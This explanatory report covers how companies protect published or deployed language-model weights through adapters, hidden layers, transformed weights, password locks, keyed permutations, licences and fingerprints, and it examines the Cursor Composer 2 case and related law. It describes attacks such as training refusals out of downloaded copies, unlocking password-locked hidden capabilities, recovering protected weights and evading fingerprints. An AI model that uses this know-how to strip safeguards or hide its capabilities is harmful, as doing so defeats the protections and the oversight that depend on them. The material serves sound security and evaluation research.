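| Transformed weights | A complete but slow model | The original numbers in some of the matrices |
| Password lock | All the weights, which give weak answers by default | A password to put in the prompt |
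| Weight key | All the weights, in an order that gives only general skills | The order that gives the specialist skills |

### Withholding the adapter

The simplest design is to publish the general model W₀ and withhold the adapter, which stores the specialist fine-tuning D. Anyone can then run, study and adapt the general model, but nobody can calculate D by subtraction without the fine-tuned weights W. If the company froze W₀ while it trained the adapter, the published file also contains no trace of the specialist data, so the extraction methods described earlier can't recover that data from it.

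Tenet is already split this way in practice, since K3 is public and Harvey has not published the adapter. Unlike Harvey, a company that trains its own general model can choose whether to release it.

A rival can still distil the specialist model if the company offers it over the internet, and can start from the same base model the company used. If the company instead gives customers the adapter to run themselves, any customer can pass the file on.

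The company also has to decide whether to put the refusals in the adapter or in the general model. Putting them in the adapter leaves the published model without them, but if they are in the general model, anyone can train them out of a downloaded copy. The company's hosted version keeps them either way.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, object that secret adapters go against the spirit of open science, because outside researchers cannot study the withheld abilities. They also point out that a server with many adapters has to load and schedule each one separately. The first objection will not deter a company that wants secrecy. The second hardly matters to a company with two or three adapters, but it would matter more to a legal software company with a separate adapter for each client. The paper cites a similar system, AdapterSwap, which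 has one adapter for each body of knowledge and limits which ones it may use for a request.

In a related design, offsite tuning, the company gives the customer a smaller imitation of its private model. The customer trains an adapter on it with confidential data, and the company attaches the adapter to the full model. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) compared offsite tuning with ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL. On one set of questions, accuracy was 19.9 per cent with offsite tuning and 32.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. On three other sets, the gap was between 0.3 and 6 points. The customer also has to send its prompts to the company whenever it uses the finished model, so the design would not help a hospital that must keep its records in the building.

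### Withholding selected layers

A company that trained a whole model itself may not want to publish any complete version of it. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the customer most of the layers in readable form and running the rest in protected hardware on the customer's premises. The customer can then fine-tune the readable layers on its own data. Protected hardware slows a large model down, so the company should hide as few layers as possible, and it has to know which ones to hide.

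An earlier design, DarkneTZ, hides only the last layer. To test this choice, Huang and colleagues tried to rebuild the hidden part as a dishonest customer might. They filled the hidden layers with random numbers, collected the original model's answers to about 51,000 general questions and instructions, and trained the rebuilt model on those answers. The table shows the rebuilt model's score as a share of the original's, averaged over a range of standard tests.

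| Model | Last layer hidden | First one or two layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding one or two early layers worked about as well as hiding the whole model. The 22 to 26 per cent figure overstates what the rebuilt models could do, because most of it comes from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. The rebuilt models scored close to zero on programming and school mathematics. When only the last layer was hidden, however, the rebuilt Llama2-70B recovered 58.6 per cent of the original's programming score and 79.6 per cent of its mathematics score.

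Hiding the first layer of Llama2-7B still protected it better than hiding the last when the researchers raised the number of training examples to 500,000. The share recovered rose to 96.9 per cent with the last layer hidden, but only to 25.8 per cent with the first layer hidden.

Early layers matter more because every later layer works on their output, so a small error at the start carries through the whole calculation. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified, infinitely deep model. If the withheld layer comes before a certain depth, replacing it with an imperfect copy almost certainly turns the lists of numbers that represent the tokens into multiples of a single list, and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Beyond that depth, this need not happen. In the experiments, the turning point for Llama2-7B was around the 14th of its 32 layers. In Phi-2, only withholding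 the very first layers gave good protection.

To decide how many layers to hide, the company can fill the first layer with random numbers, measure the model's error without retraining, and repeat this with the first two layers, the first three and so on. It stops when the error is within 5 per cent of a completely random model's error. This quick measure predicted the results of the full attack well for four models with over a billion weights, but poorly for one with 350 million. Hiding more layers than necessary can make fine-tuning less effective. As the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B rose from one to five, its accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29 to 21 per cent.

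These results depend on an opponent having to start from random numbers. That is realistic for a model unrelated to any public one, but not for a model built on a public base. Someone who received Tenet without its first two layers could substitute K3's, and the remaining layers would already contain Harvey's changes. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but the attack on disguised weights described earlier, which also started from a public base, suggests that it would recover much of the specialist skill. Hiding layers therefore suits a company that trained its own base model and kept it private.

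The company also can't easily move the withheld layers to its own servers. The first layers process the customer's text, so the customer would have to send that text out of the building. If the layers stay on the customer's premises, their secrecy depends on hardware that the customer can open.

### Transformed weights: Taylor Unswift

Wang and colleagues leave the whole model on the customer's machine but replace some of its weights with other numbers. Their method changes one step that every layer performs:

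y = W · A(z + b)

Here z comes from the layer's input, b is a list of learned offsets, A is a fixed curve called the activation function, and W is the matrix to protect. The company chooses a typical value z₀ and approximates the curve around it with a Taylor series, a sum of rising powers:

A(z + b) ≈ A(z₀ + b) + A′(z₀ + b) · (z − z₀) + ½ A″(z₀ + b) · (z − z₀)² + …

It then multiplies W into each coefficient and publishes only the products:

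Θₙ = W · A⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

The customer's program adds up Θₙ · (z − z₀)ⁿ for n from 0 to a highest power N, without needing W or b. A higher N gives a closer approximation but takes longer. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy averaged over four tests.

| Version | Time per token, compared with the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 44.0% |
| N = 0 | 1.16 | 20.7% |
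| N = 2 | 2.19 | 43.4% |
| N = 4 | 4.32 | 44.0% |
| N = 8 | 10.45 | 44.1% |

At N = 8, Mistral-7B took 8.7 times as long per token as the original, and Phi-2 took 3.9 times as long. Both stayed within 0.2 points of their original accuracy. The slowdown is deliberate, so that a hospital, for example, could try the model on its own records without sending them anywhere, then pay for the fast weights if it liked the results.

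Wang and colleagues tested whether a user could get the fast weights without paying. They replaced the protected weights with random numbers and retrained the model. Mistral-7B then averaged 7.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.1 per cent for the original. When they distilled Llama-3-8B instead, the resulting model had a perplexity of 257 on ordinary text, compared with 12.7 for the original.

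But their simulated opponent discarded the published numbers, which were the best clue. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, used those numbers to recover original weights, so the protection fails. The formula suggests why. For a single weight w, the company publishes several numbers, each equal to w times a value that depends on the same unknown offset b. Dividing one of these numbers by another cancels w and leaves a ratio that depends only on b, and anyone who works out b can then calculate w.

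Yang and colleagues argue that designs like this need exact definitions of security, as in cryptography. The weakest they propose is that no efficient opponent 𝒜 who has the released numbers W′ should recover the original W, except with a negligible probability ε:

Pr[𝒜(W′) ≈ W] ≤ ε

A stricter definition requires that nobody can get the same answers with less computation than the slow version needs. This includes attempts to speed the model up without finding W, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The definition covers only opponents who use less computation than one run of the slow model. With more computation, a rival can distil the slow model into a fast one, and no way of transforming the weights prevents this.

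Frikha and colleagues transform weights in another way. They multiply a matrix by the inverse of a random matrix R and multiply the input by R, so that the two cancel:

XW = (XR)(R⁻¹W)

About 5 per cent of GPT-2 XL's weights stay in protected hardware, which also applies R to the input. The protected model answered as accurately as an unprotected one. However, the protection depends on the assumption that the machine's owner cannot send the model questions. That may be true of a cloud provider, but not of a customer who has paid to use the model.

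### Passwords in the prompt

A company could also publish all the weights but train the model to use some skills only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out whether safety testers can uncover hidden abilities. Their results also show how well the lock would protect a company.

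They fine-tuned each model on two kinds of pairs:

- a question x with the answer of a much weaker model
- the same kind of question with the password before and after it, and the answer of a strong model

After this training, a model with 7 billion weights wrote programs about as badly as one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden skills by fine-tuning the locked models without the password.

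A single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Examples from one field of mathematics completely unlocked the other fields. Even when the researchers locked different subjects with different passwords, examples from one subject usually unlocked the others.

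An opponent may not need good examples to recover a locked model's skills. The researchers recovered most of the programming skill with reinforcement learning, only marking the model's own answers right or wrong. This failed in mathematics when the locked model's answers were almost never right, because there was almost nothing to reward.

Like a refusal, the lock is easy to remove because the skill is still in the weights. Locking the model from the start of training helped somewhat. In a small experiment on models with 18 million weights, researchers needed two to four times as many examples to remove these locks as to remove locks added by fine-tuning, but they could remove both kinds.

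Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their locks hard to break. A company could add tamper-resistant training, but the results so far give little reason to rely on it.

### Rearranging the weights with a secret key

In Tiered Language Models, published in June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues replace the secret in the prompt with a key that lists which weights to swap. Anyone who downloads the model can use its general skills. A user with the key can move about 5 per cent of the weights to other positions, which gives the model additional skills without changing the weights' values.

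Suppose that a tiny model has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight and then adds 1. The published weights are 2 and 5. For an input of 3, the public model calculates

(3 × 2 + 1) × 5 + 1 = 36

The key is the instruction "swap the two weights", which gives

(3 × 5 + 1) × 2 + 1 = 33

The key contains only positions, not weights. In a real model, it swaps larger units between layers. These are neurons, with their incoming and outgoing weights, and attention heads, the parts of a layer that mix information between tokens. The key for a model with 180 million weights swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads.

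Guessing a key is hopeless. If a key swaps k pairs among N units, and any two units can form a pair, the number of possible keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!)

With only 100 units and ten swaps, this is already about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

### Training a model for two arrangements

A model must learn to work in both arrangements, which takes two stages. Let T be the movable 5 per cent of the weights and R the other 95 per cent. L_pub is the model's error on public text in the published arrangement, and L_key is its error on the same text after the swaps.

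In the first stage, the developer trains the model from scratch on public text. The gradients g for the two groups of weights are

g_T = ∇L_key

g_R = ½ ∇L_pub + ½ ∇L_key

The published arrangement cannot influence T, so it can reduce its error only by relying on R. This prepares the public model for the second stage, when T changes.

In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains T on private data in the keyed arrangement. It looks for the T that minimises

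L_private + β · KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

L_private is the error on the private data. The second term measures how much the public model's next-token probabilities have changed during this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalises that change. The T weights thus learn the private skill in one arrangement while disturbing the other as little as possible.

### What the tests of keyed models found

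El Feghali and colleagues trained two models on English web text, one with 180 million weights and one with 650 million. The larger model took about three and a half days to train on eight H100 GPUs.

They first taught the larger model Spanish in the second stage. The keyed version improved steadily, while the public version learned no Spanish and its English got no worse. In a separate run, they taught the larger model to follow instructions. When another model judged the answers, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50 per cent to over 85 per cent, and the public version's fell to about 15 per cent.

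For the smaller model, they invented 400 people, each with an age, job, hobby and salary. The model recalled the facts about all 400 perfectly with the key and recalled none without it.

They then attacked this smaller model in three ways.

**Fine-tuning with half of the facts.** After fine-tuning on 200 of the biographies, the public version had learned those but recalled nothing from the other 200, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did just as well.

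**Using part of the key.** Applying a random selection of the correct swaps left recall near zero until the selection included more than 90 per cent of the key, after which recall rose steeply. Someone who obtains half of a key therefore gains almost nothing directly.

An attacker could look for the movable neurons by size, because private training tends to leave them with smaller weights than the others. Ranking neurons by weight size identified the movable ones with a score of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect, though the test assumed that the attacker knew how many to look for. The ranking does not show which neurons to swap with each other.

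El Feghali and colleagues contrast the first result with password locks, which open after a few examples. The comparison is fair for facts but less informative about skills, because knowing one invented salary doesn't help anyone guess another, whereas a few good programs can bring out a general ability to program. El Feghali and colleagues did not report a similar attack on the Spanish or the instruction-following model. Even if the key hides what the company taught the model, an opponent could teach the public version the same thing. For example, developers routinely train base models to follow instructions.

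The extra training can add little computation. Running the keyed arrangement at every step, as the main experiments did, roughly doubles the computation of the first stage. In separate runs with the smaller model, running it only at every 20th step added about 5 per cent. Running it less often made the keyed version slightly worse after the first stage but hardly affected how well it then learned Spanish. The public version also needed about 6 per cent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

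### Limits of the key, and what happens if it leaks

Even the larger of these two models is tiny compared with Kimi K3, and El Feghali and colleagues say that larger models may leak in new ways. They tried only three attacks. They name others that a well-equipped attacker might use, such as systematically searching for the right swaps or studying the model's activations. They offer no mathematical proof of security. Taylor Unswift also passed its developers' own tests before other researchers recovered its weights.

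A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't use the method unless the base model's developer prepared for it. Harvey, for example, could not add a key to K3, because Moonshot would have had to train K3 for two arrangements from the beginning. When the researchers randomly rearranged 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary finished model, its general-knowledge score fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent.

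The key also has to reach paying customers, any of whom can pass it on. For a model with 100 billion weights, El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the most compact key would take about 266 kilobytes, roughly one seven-thousandth of the size of a comparable adapter. They count this small size as an advantage because it makes the key easy to distribute, but it makes leaking the key just as easy. A company could release the key only to protected hardware, but such hardware has weaknesses when a customer has physical possession of it.

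Once a key is public, it works on every downloaded copy. The company can publish a new version with a different key, but the old key still unlocks the private skills in the old files. All customers at the same level also share a key, so the company cannot tell from a leaked key who leaked it. An adapter that the company runs only on its own servers avoids these problems, because the published files never contained the private skills.

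## Licences, trade secrets and proof of copying

A company that has lost some or all technical control over its model has to rely on the law. Trade secret law protects what the company still keeps to itself. Copyright may protect the weights even after publication, but this is unsettled. A licence can set conditions for using the weights. In practice, all three help only against someone the company can identify and take to court.

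### What remains a trade secret

The U.S. Code (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines trade secrets similarly. A company's training tasks, data mix and training settings can qualify, as can weights it keeps on its own servers.

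Publication ends this protection for the weights and for whatever they readily disclose.

| Item | Still a secret after the company publishes the weights? |
|---|---|
| The weights | No |
| The change made by fine-tuning, D | No, if the base model is public |
| The general purpose of the fine-tuning | Probably not, if the training was narrow |
| Training examples | Doubtful for those the model can reproduce |
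| Grading checklists, failed experiments, training software | Yes, if the company keeps them confidential |

How someone got the weights also matters. The EU Trade Secrets Directive prohibits copying files without authorisation if they contain a trade secret or if one could be deduced from them. Someone who steals unpublished weights and extracts the alignment data has therefore probably broken the law on both counts.

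Someone who extracts the same data from published weights is probably acting lawfully. legalblog.ie's *EU & Trade Secrets* lists studying, disassembling and testing a publicly available product among the lawful ways to acquire a secret. US law also permits reverse engineering. The EU rule also covers products that someone lawfully possesses, unless that person has a legal duty not to acquire the secret. A company that delivers weights to a hospital should therefore prohibit extraction in the contract.

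A harder case is data that nobody has yet extracted from published weights. The company could argue that extraction takes too much skill for the data to be "readily" available. That argument would be much weaker once someone published a working extraction method, and would fail for any data that someone posted online.

Companies also give away secrets in their own publications and can lose them when staff leave. According to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the US Ninth Circuit, information an employee has memorised can still be a trade secret. The instruction distinguishes such information from the employee's personal skills. An engineer who moves to a rival may take a general ability to train models, but not the former employer's confidential training recipe.

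### Copyright in the weights

After a company publishes a model's weights, copyright would help it more than trade secret law, because copyright does not depend on secrecy. It also applies to people who never agreed to a licence.

The argument for copyright is that people make many creative choices when they train a model, such as which data to select, what examples to write and which answers to reward. Developers also distribute weights much as they distribute software, which copyright does protect. The Kimi K3 licence, for instance, includes the weights in the "Software" and refers to its copyright holders.

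The argument against copyright in model weights is that nobody chooses the numbers. An optimisation program calculates them to make the model work well, not to express anything. US copyright law requires a human author and does not protect methods or systems. In March 2025, a US appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter, but that case concerned an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. A developer could reply that its staff are the authors and the training program is their tool.

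The claim to copyright might be stronger for fine-tuning than for the base model if lawyers or doctors wrote the examples. But copyright in those examples is separate from copyright in the weights, so a company may own every example it wrote and still have no copyright in D.

The EU also has a database right, which protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. It fits weights poorly, because a database consists of independent items that people can look up individually, whereas a single weight means nothing by itself.

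Two European rulings from November 2025 addressed whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's photographs, but in GEMA v. OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by a model were copies. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. The Munich ruling gives a company another reason to test for memorised text, since publishing weights that contain such text might count as distributing someone else's work.

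### What model licences require

Companies publish weights under very different conditions. Meta released Llama 4 under its own licence in April 2025, while OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The table compares these licences with two from Moonshot AI.

| Licence | Permitted use | Attribution | Separate agreement | Training other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Any lawful use | "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | For businesses selling model access, above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | No restriction |
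| Kimi K2.5 | Any use | "Kimi K2.5", with the same thresholds | Not required | No restriction |
| Llama 4 | Meta's acceptable-use policy applies | "Built with Llama" | Above 700 million monthly users | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Any use | Keep the licence and existing notices | Not required | No restriction |

Like Meta, MiniMax put conditions on names in its licence from early 2025. The licence required products to display "Built with MiniMax AI" and required the name of any distributed model trained with its materials to begin with "MiniMax".

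None of the licences in the table prohibits training a rival model. Hosted services are usually stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, prohibit customers from using answers to develop competing models.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K2 licence of July 2025 only added an attribution clause to the standard MIT licence. The K3 licence added the separate agreement for companies that sell access to the model. Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

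That clause applies to a company building on K3 if it gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, but not if it sells a finished product in which the model only powers certain features. Harvey can probably sell Tenet inside its legal software without a separate agreement, but might need one to let law firms fine-tune the model themselves.

A company also has to count its affiliates' revenue. If it earns $15 million in a year and its parent earns $10 million, the total of $25 million is above the threshold. The company then needs Moonshot's agreement before using K3 for *any* commercial purpose, not just selling access. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

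### Who can enforce the terms

Anyone may notice that a product breaks a licence, but normally only the owner of the rights can sue.

| Term or right | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, revenue limits and bans on certain uses | The model's developer | Users who accepted the licence, or any user if copyright protects the weights |
| Ban on training rivals from a hosted model | The host | The customer who accepted the terms |
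| Limits on copying and extraction in an on-premises contract | The supplier | The customer |
| Trade secret | The secret's owner | Whoever took it, and others who use it when they know or should know that it was stolen |

The uncertainty over copyright matters most when weights reach someone who has no contract with the company. Suppose a customer breaks its contract and posts a model's weights online, and a stranger downloads them. If copyright protects the weights, the company can sue the stranger for copying them. If it does not, the company may have a claim only against its customer, unless trade secret law still applies.

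An anonymous downloader is harder still to reach. People can often download published weights without giving a name, then run them on machines that send nothing back to the developer. The company first has to discover the violation. It may then need a court order to get the user's details from a website or internet provider, and those details may lead to a false name or a country where a US or EU judgment has little effect. Even if the company wins, it might not recover its legal costs from an individual.

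Licences work better against established businesses, which have customers, assets and a reputation to lose. A large cloud company cannot easily hide that it sells access to K3, but a business that uses the model under another name may go unnoticed for longer.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere, which develops the coding platform Cursor, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026. The announcement did not mention that Anysphere had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

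Outsiders identified Composer 2's base model almost immediately. A user on X posted as evidence the model name that Cursor had left in its API connection, so nobody needed to compare weights or test for a fingerprint. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, another user asked Cursor to confirm the finding and quoted the attribution clause from the K2.5 licence.

In its response, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership".

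Cursor then confirmed the origin of its model. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, attributed only about a quarter of the final model's compute to the base and the rest to Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called the failure to name the base "a miss". Cursor's Rush later named Kimi K2.5 and thanked the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

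The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Cursor chose K2.5 as its base model. Cursor compared models on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently it could run them. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large, mostly programming dataset. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. It rewarded correct code, coding style and good communication, and penalised bad habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Unlike Harvey, it updated all the weights instead of training an adapter. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, 37 per cent more than Composer 1.5.

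Under the public terms alone, Cursor appears to have broken the licence by leaving out the name "Kimi K2.5". In November 2025, it had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or over $80 million a month, about four times the threshold for displaying the name. But Moonshot, the party that could have complained, chose not to and described the use as authorised. The private agreement may have replaced the public terms, and outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor had to display the name without seeing that agreement.

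### The House report on Chinese models

Cursor's choice of base model soon became a political problem. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that in April 2026, two Republican-led committees of the US House of Representatives asked Anysphere (Cursor's parent company) and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The committees later added DoorDash to the investigation, which was still under way when SpaceX bought Cursor in August.

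The committees published their report on 20 November. CNBC, which had obtained an advance copy, was first to report that Anysphere intended to look into dropping Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, points out that this is only a plan to explore dropping them, with no decision or timetable. Cursor and SpaceX did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

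In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States later spent billions of dollars removing. It argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. For example, the origin of Composer 2 became public only after an outside developer identified it.

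The report presents findings but also makes a political case, and it recommends support for American open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and identifies no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

### What a company inherits from its base model

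A company that fine-tunes a public model is bound by that model's licence. Moonshot's conditions also cover derivative works, so Cursor could not avoid them by changing every weight or renaming the model. Moonshot provides K3 "as is", with no guarantee, and accepts no liability for the model or its answers.

The company may also inherit behaviour it did not choose. The House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This does not show that Composer 2 does the same, but a company in Cursor's position should test for it. Further training may remove such a tendency, leave it unchanged or make it harder to notice.

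Replacing the base model can be expensive. Cursor could reuse its training data and tasks, but it would have to repeat its own training, which by Robinson's estimate took about three times as much compute as training the base model. The next version, Composer 2.5, still used Kimi K2.5 as its base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Companies that have changed a model less can switch more easily. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

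A company can lose customers because of where its base model comes from. The House committees recommend banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with few exceptions. They also want a standard for recording a model's origin. If Congress adopted both, a supplier to the government might have to disclose which base model it fine-tuned, and replace that model if it was developed in China.

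A downloaded base model protects a company from one risk of hosted models, which is that the supplier can cut off access. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on 28 August that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. The 76 days' notice was the longest that the contract provided for. Moonshot could not switch off a copy of K2.5 that Cursor had downloaded, although it might be able to end Cursor's commercial agreement or stop Fireworks from serving the model.

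### EU rules for open and modified models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers from 2 August 2026.

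Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not from those on copyright and the training summary. The summary need not include the data itself, but a company cannot use the exemption to hide the broad sources of its alignment data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

To qualify, a company must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, so Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify, while Apache 2.0 does. The guidelines do not bind courts.

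A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a developer. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If C_base is the original training compute and C_mod the compute for the modification, the company counts as a new developer when

C_mod > C_base / 3

Robinson estimates that modifying the base model to make Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as training the base model, which is about nine times the threshold. Cursor could still argue that a model specialised in coding is not general-purpose. If the rules apply, Cursor's duties cover only its changes, including the new training data.

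Most companies that fine-tune a large model will probably stay below this threshold, but they may still have duties for the product they sell. For example, a medical system that the Act classifies as high-risk has to meet the rules for such systems even if its model is open-source.

### Recognising a copy by planted answers

Cursor's users found the name of the base model, but someone who copies a model deliberately will remove such clues. Before releasing the weights, a company can plant fingerprints by fine-tuning the model on secret questions with answers that no other model is likely to give. If a suspicious service later gives those answers, it is probably running a copy.

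Suppose that the company asks n planted questions and an unrelated model gives each planted answer by chance with probability p. If the questions are independent, the probability of at least k matches is the sum, for i from k to n, of

n! / (i! · (n − i)!) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The table shows the results for 20 questions when the company requires at least three matches.

| Model tested | Chance of each planted answer | Chance of at least three matches |
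|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model, unusual answers | 0.1% | About 1 in 900,000 |
| Unrelated model, easily guessed answers | 10% | 32% |
| Altered copy that keeps some fingerprints | 30% | 96% |

With unusual answers, the company could test 1,000 unrelated services with only about a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing any of them, and could still recognise a copy that had lost most of its fingerprints. The company would wrongly accuse a third of innocent services if it ran the same test with answers that are easy to guess, so it should measure p on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

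In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without making it less useful, and the fingerprints persisted after standard fine-tuning. A large supply helps because the company reveals a fingerprint's question when it tests a suspected service, and the operator can record that question and block it next time.

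Merging is a different threat. Someone can average a company's model with another model built on the same base:

W′ = W₀ + ½D + ½D₂

Only half of the company's change remains after the merge, which may be too little to produce the planted answer. *MergePrint* (2024), by Yamabe and colleagues, addresses this by simulating a merge while planting the fingerprint, much as tamper-resistant training simulates an attack.

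A copier who looks for fingerprints is much harder to catch. Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten published fingerprinting methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) and got past all ten while keeping the models useful. Finding a fingerprint therefore supports a claim of copying more strongly than failing to find one counts against it.

### Recognising a copy by its weights

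If the company can obtain the suspicious model's weights, it can compare them with its own. It need not have planted anything. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

cos(W, W′) = (W · W′) / (‖W‖ · ‖W′‖)

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If the change is a tenth as large as the original weights and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights is about 0.995. Two unrelated matrices of random numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, typically have a similarity that differs from zero by only about 0.0002.

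But a high score may show only that two models share a base. Harvey's Tenet and a rival's model would resemble each other if both came from K3, even if neither company had copied the other. To find out whether the rival copied the *fine-tuning*, Harvey would have to subtract K3 from both models and compare the changes:

cos(W − W₀, W′ − W₀)

This comparison can also detect a merge. If the rival averages the company's model with another whose change is equally large but unrelated, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Two companies that train for similar tasks may change their models in somewhat similar ways, so a fair test needs to include models that companies trained independently.

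A copier can hide the similarity by reordering neurons or rescaling weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so the comparison has to ignore order and scale, as the attacks on disguised weights did. The comparison also requires access to the copy's weights. A company that suspects a hosted service can start by testing it with planted questions, but may need a court order to get the weights.

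### OML: connecting fingerprints to payment

A fingerprint is more useful if the person who used the copy has already agreed to a penalty. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", proposes combining fingerprints with such agreements. Users would run the model on their own machines but need the owner's permission for each request.

In the ideal version, the user sends the owner a coded form of the question x, called h(x). The owner uses a secret key k to return a permission token

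pₓ = σ(h(x), k)

The model gives its normal answer only if it receives the right token along with the user's question, x. Without that token, it gives a poor answer. The owner can therefore charge for each request and refuse prohibited ones, and the user does not have to reveal the question itself.

The check has to be mixed so deeply into the calculation that removing it ruins the model, because a user could delete a simple check at the start of the program. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible in theory if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program disguise, exists for the kind of model in question. They also prove that no version can resist an opponent with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Even an ordinary opponent can use authorised answers to train a substitute, so the owner has to limit how many it permits.

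Their practical version, OML 1.0, relies on fingerprints and on financial penalties for unauthorised use, such as the loss of a deposit, instead of this built-in lock. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" because the owner can act only after a violation.

For this to deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the profit. If a host can gain G by cheating and the owner detects it with probability q, the deposit C has to satisfy

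q · C > G

With the 96 per cent detection rate from the earlier example, a host that could gain $50,000 would need to deposit more than about $52,000. If the host hid most fingerprints and detection fell to 10 per cent, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000.

This could suit a company that licenses its model to a limited number of known hosts, but it does not reach an anonymous downloader who never paid a deposit. Cheng and colleagues also note that a later penalty may be enough for collecting payment, while preventing harmful answers requires a check before the model runs. A fingerprint can help a company claim its money or have a copy taken down, but it cannot restore refusals that someone has removed or make extracted training data secret again.
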